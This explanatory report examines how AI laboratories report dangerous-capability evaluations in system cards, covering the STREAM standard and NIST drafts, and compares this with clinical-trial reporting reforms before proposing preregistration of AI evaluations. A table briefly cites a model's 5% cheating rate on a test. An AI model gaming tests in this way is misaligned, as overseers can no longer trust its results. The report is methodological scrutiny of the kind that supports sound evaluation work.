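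Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. Suppose Heron's 500 chemistry questions came from a longer test of 800. A card that reports only the 72.0% earns nothing for the criterion on the number of items. A card that also states that Heron answered 500 questions earns half a point. For the full point, Heron's makers must also give the total of 800 and explain how they chose the 500, since 72% on the hardest questions would be more impressive than 72% on a random selection. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

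The card itself must include the details. If a benchmark's makers published human experts' scores in their paper, the laboratory must repeat those scores in the card so that readers have all the evidence in one place.

A laboratory may leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the name of a pathogen or a way around a safeguard. It can still get credit for those details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the card includes an attestation, which is that party's statement about the restricted evidence. The laboratory can also black out the dangerous parts of sample questions, provided that readers can still see how complex the task is.

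### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out before the standard. They were among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports.

Two analysts independently rated most of the tests against every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst initially rated the Gemini card. All three researchers then met and settled disagreements by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the ratings.

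The procedure is careful, but all three researchers had helped write STREAM. The body of their paper also doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed, although STREAM requires laboratories to report this when people grade a test.

Reed and colleagues merged the alternative criteria, leaving 23. For 16 of these, at least one card met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of the 16, at least one card met it fully. No card met any of the other seven, even partly.

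Individual tests did much worse than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. The best results for any test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's card and 5 of 19 in Google's. (The 20 and the 23 may be swapped. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA was open-ended, so the grading criteria should apply to it, while Anthropic's 11 of 23 was for a set of tests that are normally multiple-choice.)

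The laboratories could fill many of the gaps in their reports by adopting each other's reporting practices. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

Human scores can change how readers interpret a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The comparison is unfair on the virology test because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

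The seven criteria that no card met include sample questions, a full description of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the laboratory's conclusion. Laboratories may worry that sample questions would help attackers or end up in training data, but publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed carries little risk. If a laboratory wants to keep its elicitation methods private for commercial reasons, an outside party could review them.

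The third gap, which is harder to excuse, is that Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how the results would combine to give a higher risk level. If a laboratory can weigh the tests as it likes after seeing the scores, readers can't tell whether any realistic set of results would have led to a different conclusion.

### The virology test

A card needs to describe how a test was scored, because the scoring can change how models compare. On the virology test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures, OpenAI used the format with one right answer per question in the o3 card, and o1 and o3 tied at 59%. SecureBio, the test's developer, recommends a harder format in which models must find every right answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

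Someone who read only OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio's later results suggest that o3 was better. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its ceiling, where better models no longer score higher.

Chance could also explain the tie. If we treat the two models' scores as independent, a nine-point gap exceeds chance only on a test with more than about 225 questions. On a test of that size, two models could easily get the same score even if one were really several points better. The question sets also differed slightly between the formats. The evidence supports an improvement but doesn't establish that the easier test had reached its ceiling.

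OpenAI stated which format it had used. It couldn't have warned readers that this format differed from SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published the recommendation after the card came out. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed the test from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

### Newer cards and other standards

Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating their analysis on newer ones. Cards from 2026 are detailed in some places and not in others. Anthropic's September card states which scores on its long virology tasks the company considers notable. It also gives the number of attempts behind its Terminal-Bench results, but not the formulas for their error bars. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the number of items in its hallucination test, which is one of the easiest details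 to provide. Most of these examples concern tests outside STREAM's subject, so they are weak evidence of how the chemical and biological sections would score.

STREAM still seems to be at version 1. McCaslin and colleagues expected that it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. They gave only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. In November 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide to these trials, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" appears to be short for "super intelligence". Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

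AI 800-2, NIST's January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmarks, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. This makes it broader than STREAM, which covers only what a laboratory reports about a test. Following AI 800-2 is voluntary.

NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March but doesn't appear to have finished it, since its list of AI news showed no final version in early December. NIST didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders may see only those that commenters posted themselves. One example is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research on the reliability of AI agents.

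In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts or marking schemes between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With such a record, OpenAI could have explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had two different scores on ExploitBench. The guidance also allows evaluators to use different prompts for different models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, as long as they grade all the answers the same way. Readers need to know the prompts to judge such a comparison.

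*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each score covers a whole company rather than an individual test. The average was about 41 out of 100, and IBM got 95. The indicators changed from the previous edition, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a company became more secretive.

The scores probably depend partly on cooperation, because a company that writes its own transparency report can include facts that outsiders wouldn't find. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the index team prepared the reports for Anthropic and five others. The index helps compare how much companies disclose, but a company could score high and still publish wrong numbers.

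### Which detail allows which check?

The table below matches each detail to the check it makes possible. The last column shows whether a card needs the detail to fully meet STREAM's criteria. Many of the cases come from coding or mathematics tests, which STREAM doesn't formally cover.

| Detail | Check it makes possible | Case where it mattered | In STREAM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Whether the score is arithmetically possible, and how far it could move by chance | GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | Yes |
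| Items left out, and why | Comparing models on the same items | GPT-5's 23 missing SWE-bench tasks | Yes |
| Number of runs | Whether an average is possible | GPT-5's launch scores, which don't fit a single run | Yes |
| Model version | Matching claims across documents, and rerunning the test on the same model | Heron's February checkpoint | Yes |
| Harness, effort and limits | Rerunning the test, and explaining a gap | GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes |
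| Answer format and scoring rule | Whether two scores are comparable | o1 and o3 on the virology test | Yes |
| Refused items | Recalculating the score with and without them | Fable 5's 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond | Partly |
| Error bar, and what it covers | Whether a gap is larger than chance | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Partly |
| Threshold, and when the laboratory set it | Whether the conclusion follows from the score | Opus 4's bioweapons trial | Yes |
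| Values behind each chart | Comparing the chart with the text without digitizing | Anthropic's capability index | No |
| Item-level results | Recalculating the score | Opus 4's 5% cheating rate | No |
| Dated list of corrections | Telling a corrected number from a misquoted one | GPT-6 Astra's launch post | No |

The entry for error bars is "partly" because STREAM lets the laboratory choose the measure of uncertainty. The laboratory must give the confidence level and the number of runs, but it need not give the formula or say what kind of variation the error bar covers.

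One of STREAM's own example answers gives an imaginary model a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, or 5.2 points either side of the mean. Another example gives the standard deviation as 8.2 points. If that describes the variation between runs, the interval should extend 1.96 × 8.2 / √10, or 5.1 points, either way. The printed interval is almost the same, so it seems to cover only the variation between runs. If the test had 50 right-or-wrong questions, an interval for the score on other questions like them would extend about 14 points either way.

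NIST recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. It tested its own statistical modeling approach on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. A laboratory could follow the recommendation in one sentence, such as "The interval covers variation between runs on these 50 questions, not variation between questions."

### What STREAM leaves out

STREAM would have prevented some past confusion if laboratories had applied it to all their tests. OpenAI would have had to disclose in its first GPT-5 chart that 23 SWE-bench tasks were missing. It would also have had to report the number of items behind Astra's hallucination rate and, from the start, the 300-turn limit on ExploitBench.

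STREAM would have helped less with the errors listed in Anthropic's changelogs. It allows a score to appear in the text, a table or a clearly labelled chart, and doesn't require the laboratory to release the plotted values. A chart with a reversed caption could therefore get full credit. STREAM also requires only one sample question and answer per test. That helps readers judge the test's difficulty, but they would need the mark for every item to recalculate the score.

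The STREAM standard has no criterion for corrections. A laboratory could replace a score without disclosing the change and keep its rating, because both versions of the card contain a score. STREAM also applies to a single document, so a card can meet every criterion even if the launch post or risk report gives a different number.

STREAM has two other gaps that affect comparisons between models. It has no specific criterion for the source and date of a score copied from a rival, so readers might not be able to trace a change like the one in Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score. It also doesn't cover how a laboratory builds a composite index such as Anthropic's. To check one, readers need to know the anchors, the benchmarks and the rule for leaving out models.

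### Do checklists reward form over substance?

Critics of checklists often object that a laboratory can fill in every field and still run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues agree. They write that a card can meet their standard, STREAM, even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives reviewers enough information to find the flaws. For the same reason, they warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, a mistake readers may make when they see a high score.

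They try to prevent box-ticking by asking for specific facts. A question like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" tends to get a vague paragraph, so they replaced such questions with narrower ones about the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also dropped requirements that had no clear value for reviewers.

This makes empty answers harder, but several criteria still give a laboratory full credit for explaining why it didn't do something. For example, a laboratory that never compared its automated grader with human graders can get the full point by briefly explaining why. A laboratory must also state whether it registered its interpretation in advance, but it can answer "no" and still get credit. Two laboratories could therefore get the same STREAM score even if one had checked its grader and registered its thresholds and the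 other had done neither.

That is a good reason not to rank laboratories by their STREAM scores, but the criteria are still worth keeping, because a reader who learns that nobody checked the grader knows to trust the result less. Specific answers are also easier to check than vague ones. Nobody can test a bare statement that experts graded Heron's answers. But if Heron's makers write that three experts graded all 500 answers and agreed on 96.3%, a reader can calculate that 96.3% of 500 is 481.5, which isn't a whole number, and ask what happened.

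McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template. A completed template still has to be checked, though. In STREAM's own examples, an imaginary model's 47.3% result is based on ten runs in one place and five in another, with the same confidence interval both times.

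## What did reporting reforms in clinical trials achieve?

The CONSORT checklist, which STREAM cites as a precedent, is one of several reforms that medicine adopted after researchers found that published reports of clinical trials were incomplete and often too flattering. Researchers have since studied these reforms and found effects ranging from large to barely visible.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill), and then measure outcomes such as deaths or scores on a depression questionnaire. The primary outcome is the one researchers should use to judge whether the treatment worked. They should choose it before the trial starts and record it in the protocol, the trial's written plan.

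### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it plans to use as evidence and exactly how it will analyse the data. It must then submit the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. The FDA's files therefore cover failed trials as well as successful ones.

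*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared those files with the medical journals, covering 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, matching the verdict | Published as positive, against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
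| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were presented as positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 trials (51%) as positive. In the 11 papers that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the primary outcome. Nine of them omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The published trials averaged 0.37 by the FDA's figures, so leaving out the unpublished trials added about 0.06, and the way journals presented the published ones added about 0.04.

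The drugs beat placebo in the FDA's data, but by less than the published papers had led doctors to believe. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Publication bias may also be unusually bad for antidepressants. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, which made the same comparison for antipsychotics, found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished and that the journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effects was not statistically significant.

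### Registration

Scandals over withheld results led journals and lawmakers to reform trial reporting. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit for $2.5 million over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes this case and the criticism of Merck and Pfizer for withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease.

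Registration makes it harder to hide a trial, because its existence becomes public before anyone knows the result. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes several leading journals, announced that its members would publish only registered trials. From 2005, researchers had to register before enrolling patients. Registrations rose by 73% in five months. A US law, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post their results.

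Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the antidepressant comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and companies published all 15 of those accurately. They also accurately published 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, while the 2008 paper's counts give 3 of 36, or 8%. One trial seems to have changed category, which makes little difference.)

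The list of trials in the 2022 paper suggests that registration helped. Companies published all eight negative trials that have a registry number, six of them accurately, but only one of the seven without a number. However, five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so that drug's history could explain much of the pattern.

The two registered trials with inaccurate reports had both failed on their primary outcomes. The company combined them in one paper and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant result. Registration may have stopped the company from hiding the trials, but it didn't prevent this change in the analysis.

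Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

### Did registration make positive results rarer?

If researchers had been picking their best results after seeing the data, registration should have reduced the number of successful trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

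Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 later trials (56%) could have looked positive, which is almost exactly the rate among the earlier trials.

The fall suggests that registration mattered, but Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it was the cause, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. They ruled out tougher comparisons as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They couldn't rule out better routine care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, or the institute's greater involvement in running the later trials.

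Their tables contain two more reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before the registry opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if it had registered any time before publication, so some researchers may have registered after years of collecting data.

The trials also changed which outcomes they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes were on indirect measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Most of the later trials counted heart attacks, strokes or deaths. This change can't explain the whole fall in the success rate, because among trials that measured such events, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

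### Late results and unused fines

The 2007 law gave researchers a year after collecting the last primary-outcome data to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials it covered. A 2016 rule settled this and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Researchers had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, counting late postings, for 63.8%. The share posted on time stopped rising in July 2018.

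After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. US government trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%. The organisations that ran the most trials were also far more likely to report on time than those that ran the fewest, which suggests that many late reports came from a lack of staff and procedures rather than a wish to hide bad news.

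DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record of any fine. An FDA analyst had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance without legal action.

Enforcement has increased only slightly since. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 warning letters since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, as of April 2026. DeVito and colleagues had already found 2,487 breaches by September 2019. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

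FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of the first eight notices shows no fines. The notices may still have had some effect, because all six sent before 2026 have a response letter, dated three to ten months later. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, campaigners petitioned the FDA to publish its warning letters and start fining offenders, and the agency agreed to publish the letters but refused to commit to fines.

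In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the registry. DeVito and colleagues' figures imply 36% in 2019, so reporting may have improved slightly, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of study. Posting is also still slow. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the average delay exceeded the one-year limit for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024.

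*Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports a more encouraging trend, with the median time to post results falling from 29 months for trials from 2007 to 10 months for trials from 2020. These figures overstate the improvement, because the analysis came out in 2022 and could include a 2020 trial only if its researchers had posted results quickly.

Many trials fall outside the US law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 completed trials with no results in the registry, and the law, as the study applied it, covered only four of them. Researchers sometimes publish results that they don't post in the registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted results in the registry for 46% of 1,091 trials but had reported results somewhere for 81% within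 five years.

Because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance, a group at Oxford University built a website that does. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* names each overdue trial and its sponsor, and the group was still updating it in November 2026. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, had argued for this kind of public audit and for holding individuals accountable. Europe may be moving towards penalties, as GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has begun enforcing EU rules on disclosing results.

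### Switched outcomes

A trial can be registered, finished and published on time and still mislead if its researchers report different outcomes from the ones they registered. This is outcome switching. Suppose a useless drug is tested on 12 independent outcomes. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one outcome favours the drug is about 26%. Researchers who measure all 12 and report the best one can make the drug look effective. (Real outcomes tend to move together, which makes the chance smaller.)

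CONSORT doesn't forbid changing outcomes, because there are often good reasons to do so. It asks researchers to disclose the change and explain it.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals enforced this. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial in five journals that CONSORT listed as endorsers. They compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial or, if they couldn't find one, with the registry entry. When the outcomes didn't match, they sent the journal a short correction letter. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

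Of 67 trials, 58 needed a letter correcting misreported outcomes. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
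| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The two journals that rejected every letter had the most accurate primary outcomes, and the two that accepted every letter had the least accurate, though on very few trials. As with changelogs in system cards, a journal's record of published corrections is a poor guide to how many errors it prints. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, by which time many readers would have moved on. (COMPare's paper gives *The Lancet*'s total as 16 letters in one table and 15 in another. Only 16 fits the overall total of 23.)

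Editors gave several reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it didn't have space for every outcome, but its trial reports added an average of 2.9 new outcomes each without disclosing that they were new. It also denied that it required authors to follow CONSORT, and suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Editors at *Annals* wrote that deciding outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries the registries' responsibility.

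Some of the journals' objections were reasonable. Registry entries can be vague or out of date, and many of the mismatches concerned minor outcomes that wouldn't have changed a trial's conclusion. But 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome. COMPare's checking was also accurate. The team knew of two errors among its 756 discrepancies and acknowledged both. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* disputed the findings on one trial, its editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment.

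Registered Reports, a newer approach, remove much of the incentive to switch outcomes. Before the researchers have any results, journals review the study plan and decide whether to publish. According to Turner and colleagues, more than 300 journals in various fields offered this by 2021, but few of them were major medical journals.

### The CONSORT checklist

The CONSORT reporting guideline began in 1996 because many trial reports left out basic facts readers needed to judge them, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to groups. Its developers revised it in 2001 and 2010. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the current version in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. It has 30 items and a diagram showing how many patients entered, left and finished the trial. To develop it, they surveyed 317 people about possible changes and discussed the results with 30 experts.

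The 2025 version has a new section on open science. Researchers must now state where readers can find the statistical analysis plan and how they can get the analysis code and anonymised data on each patient. They must also disclose important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they hadn't specified in advance. The checklist doesn't require researchers to share their data, because they can meet the data-sharing item by writing that the data aren't available, but readers can then see that they refused.

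The best evidence on CONSORT's effect is a review by Cochrane, a medical evidence organisation, that Hopewell and colleagues summarise. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and found that journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items than journals that didn't. Endorsement may not have caused the difference, because journals with more staff and stricter editors may be more likely to endorse a checklist.

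Reports have also improved over time. Among the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, the share of reports that clearly identified a primary outcome rose from 77% before 2000 to 100% afterwards. The share with a patient-flow diagram rose from 17% to 56%, so 44% of the later reports still lacked a diagram that CONSORT had recommended for years.

Endorsing a reporting standard has little effect if nobody checks compliance. In a 2012 study of how five leading journals applied CONSORT's guidance on abstracts, Hopewell and other researchers found that abstracts improved in journals whose editors actively enforced the guidance, but not in journals that only published it or ignored it. Similarly, all five journals in COMPare were listed as endorsing CONSORT, yet all five published reports that broke its rules.

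### Full reports and patient data

A published paper summarizes a trial in a few pages, while the clinical study report that a company gives a regulator can run to thousands. Two cases showed how much the full record can differ from the published paper.

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu partly because they expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 analysis of ten company trials, most of which the manufacturer, Roche, had never published in full. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out to the Cochrane researchers who had relied on that analysis. They asked Roche for the full reports and got them in 2013, after a long public campaign with the *BMJ*. In their 2014 review, Jefferson and colleagues concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and that the trials didn't show it kept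 people out of hospital.

The argument continued after the reports. In 2015 another team, with funding from Roche, analysed data on individual patients and found fewer chest complications and hospital admissions among adults with confirmed flu. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count everyone who took the drug or only those with confirmed infections, which outsiders couldn't have debated without the full data.

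Study 329 tested paroxetine, the drug in the 2004 lawsuit, in 275 depressed adolescents. The original 2001 paper presented the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury and colleagues obtained the company's full report and patient records and reanalysed the trial according to its protocol. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), they reported that paroxetine worked no better than placebo and that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were more common among patients taking it. They examined the patient records of only about a third of the participants because the records were so long.

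Both teams had to press a company for access. In 2014, the European Medicines Agency tried to make access routine by adopting a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with applications to sell a drug. It released the first reports in 2016. Two years later it suspended most publication because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and it didn't start again until 2023. The policy let outsiders read reports without campaigning for them, but only while the agency had the staff to prepare them. The agency left publishing data on individual patients for a later stage.

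### Trials that may never have happened

The reforms described so far assume that a trial took place and that its data are real. Some published trials contain invented data, and their reports can still satisfy every item on a checklist. People who combine trials in systematic reviews therefore need a way to decide which ones to trust.

INSPECT-SR (Wilkinson et al., 2025) is a tool that gives reviewers questions to answer about each trial. They look for retractions and published concerns, check registration and ethical approval, ask whether the researchers could plausibly have recruited so many patients so quickly, and look for copied text and impossible numbers. GRIM, the test for impossible averages, can help with the search for impossible numbers. The reviewers then judge how worried they are about the trial as a whole. The tool is too new for anyone to know how much it will improve reviews,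 and honest mistakes can trigger many of the same warnings as fraud.

Summaries alone often aren't enough to detect invented data. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, found false data far more often in submitted trials when he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data than when he had only the manuscript. Part of the difference arose because editors asked for spreadsheets when they were already suspicious, but repeated blocks of numbers are visible only in a spreadsheet.

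### Which reforms needed enforcement?

None of these reforms worked well when people were simply trusted to follow them. CONSORT came closest, and its voluntary use probably made reports somewhat more complete. The table compares who checks compliance with each reform and what happens to people who ignore it.

| Reform | Who checks | Cost of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting trials to the FDA | FDA statisticians, with raw data | The drug may not be approved | A record that includes failed trials |
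| Registration | Journal editors | Leading journals may refuse the paper | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| Posting results | The FDA, rarely, and outside trackers | A fine that the FDA hasn't used | 41% on time by 2019 |
| Reporting the planned outcomes | Usually nobody | Usually nothing | 76% of primary outcomes correct |
| CONSORT checklist | Some editors | Usually nothing | More complete reports, cause unproven |
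| Access to full reports and data | Independent researchers | Bad publicity | Different conclusions about Tamiflu and paroxetine |

Registration spread quickly because journals controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted, and because an editor can check for a registration number in seconds. Comparing the outcomes in a paper with those in the protocol takes hours, and the same editors mostly didn't do it. Journals also don't always enforce the registration rule. Only 64% of the California trials were registered in advance, and Turner and colleagues note that many journals still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

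The record on posting trial results shows that a penalty nobody expects to pay has little effect. It doesn't show whether enforced penalties would work, because the FDA has never imposed any. Companies may have complied more often than universities because they need the FDA's approval for their next drug, and universities usually don't.

Outside monitors found most of the problems but had little power to fix them. COMPare documented 58 misreported trials, and the *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one. The Tamiflu researchers succeeded after four years, with support from a major journal. Monitors were most useful where they could rely on someone else's records. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's files, and DeVito and colleagues needed the registry. An AI laboratory publishes its own system cards, so no journal editor can refuse one for lacking a registration number.

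## How would registration and data release work for AI evaluations?

A laboratory could voluntarily register its tests by publishing what it will measure, and how, before it sees any results. Readers could then check whether it changed its plan after seeing the results. If the laboratory also released the data behind its scores, readers could check whether it calculated the scores correctly.

### A sample entry

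Suppose Heron's makers had registered their chemistry test on 9 February, about three weeks before the system card came out:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The version we release to customers. If it changes after the test, we will repeat the test and report both scores |
| Benchmark | 500 questions, drawn at random from the 800 in the full test |
| Harness | No tools, high effort, at most 20,000 tokens per question |
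| Number of runs | One |
| Main measure | Share of the 500 questions that Heron gets right. Crashes and refusals count as wrong |
| Threshold | 75%, the human experts' average. Heron gets stricter safeguards if the upper end of its 95% interval reaches 75% |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 500 questions. Start again only if more than 25 crash, and publish both runs |
| Already tried | Four prompts on an earlier checkpoint, which scored 58% to 63% |

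Under this entry, Heron's ten crashed questions count as wrong, and the laboratory can't raise the score from 72.0% to 73.5% by dropping them.

The threshold matters more. Heron scored 72.0%, which is below the 75% threshold, but its 95% interval extends to 75.9%, so the registered rule triggers stricter safeguards. A laboratory that chose its rule after seeing the result could have compared only the score with the threshold and decided that Heron didn't need them.

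### What registration would expose

OpenAI's launch tables give each model's best score at any effort level. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's ability even if effort makes no difference. If Heron's true score is 72% at each of six effort levels, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the six will average about 73.3%. Registration would require OpenAI to either name one effort level in advance or register the maximum as its measure. Ideally, OpenAI would also publish all six scores.

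If the registration entry had specified maximum effort, OpenAI would also have had to disclose any change in effort level when it raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score just before launch.

Anthropic reported its slope ratio for three breakpoints, but readers can't tell which one it would have chosen before seeing the results.

Laboratories can also leave out whole benchmarks. Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain in *PREP-Eval* that some of the largest developers disclose very little in recent cards about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. A registered list of benchmarks and variants would make both practices easier to spot.

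Registration can't catch a reversed caption or a mistyped score, because a plan contains no results.

### Existing proposals

PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains any departures from the plan. They can publish the plan or show it only to a trusted reviewer.

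Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples. Five are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical, so the examples don't show how well the protocol works on a live evaluation.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that registration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, although some researchers think it is pointless in such cases. Cheap experiments let researchers try hundreds of settings and publish only one. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices to test language models for anchoring, a human bias in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse.

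Vaccaro's template therefore has a field where researchers list everything they tried beforehand, like the last row of Heron's entry. It also allows staged plans, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot score exceeds 90%. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie about what they tried, but a dated public record makes lying riskier.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a study before the model it will use exists. They looked for prompts and settings that produced false findings, such as that chatbots had written peer reviews from 2020. They then checked whether each setup also produced a false finding with the next model released. It did not in 73.9% of cases on the peer-review task and 72.7% on a food-diary task.

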